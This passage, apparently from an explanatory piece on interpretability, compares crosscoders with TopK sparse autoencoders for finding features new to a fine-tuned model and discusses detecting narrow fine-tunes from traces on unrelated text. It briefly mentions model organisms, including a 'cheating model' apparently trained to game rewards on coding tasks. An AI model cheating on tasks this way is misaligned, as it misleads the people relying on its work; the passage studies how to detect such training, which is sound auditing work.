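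One way to correct for this is to keep a fixed number of active features per token, as TopK SAEs do, and drop the penalty on length. There is then no penalty for a weak direction, and a shared feature takes up only one of the limited active slots, while two separate features would take up two. A researcher can also test directly whether a feature is new by taking its direction from the fine-tuned model, scaling it by the feature's value on each token, and checking how much of the base model's activation it explains, including the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. If it explains about as much there as in the fine-tuned model, the feature isn't new.

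Detecting a narrow fine-tune may not require a dictionary, because its subject can show up on unrelated text, as "reward" did while a model organism was doing multiplication. Nanda was very impressed that the lens brought up such an unexpected word, but thinks this kind of training tends to disturb a model's internals. The trace doesn't always appear on unrelated text, and the cheating model's signal appeared only on coding requests. A comparison that finds such traces has detected training on a narrow subject. Ordinary post-training covers many subjects at once, so it may not leave traces that are as easy to read.
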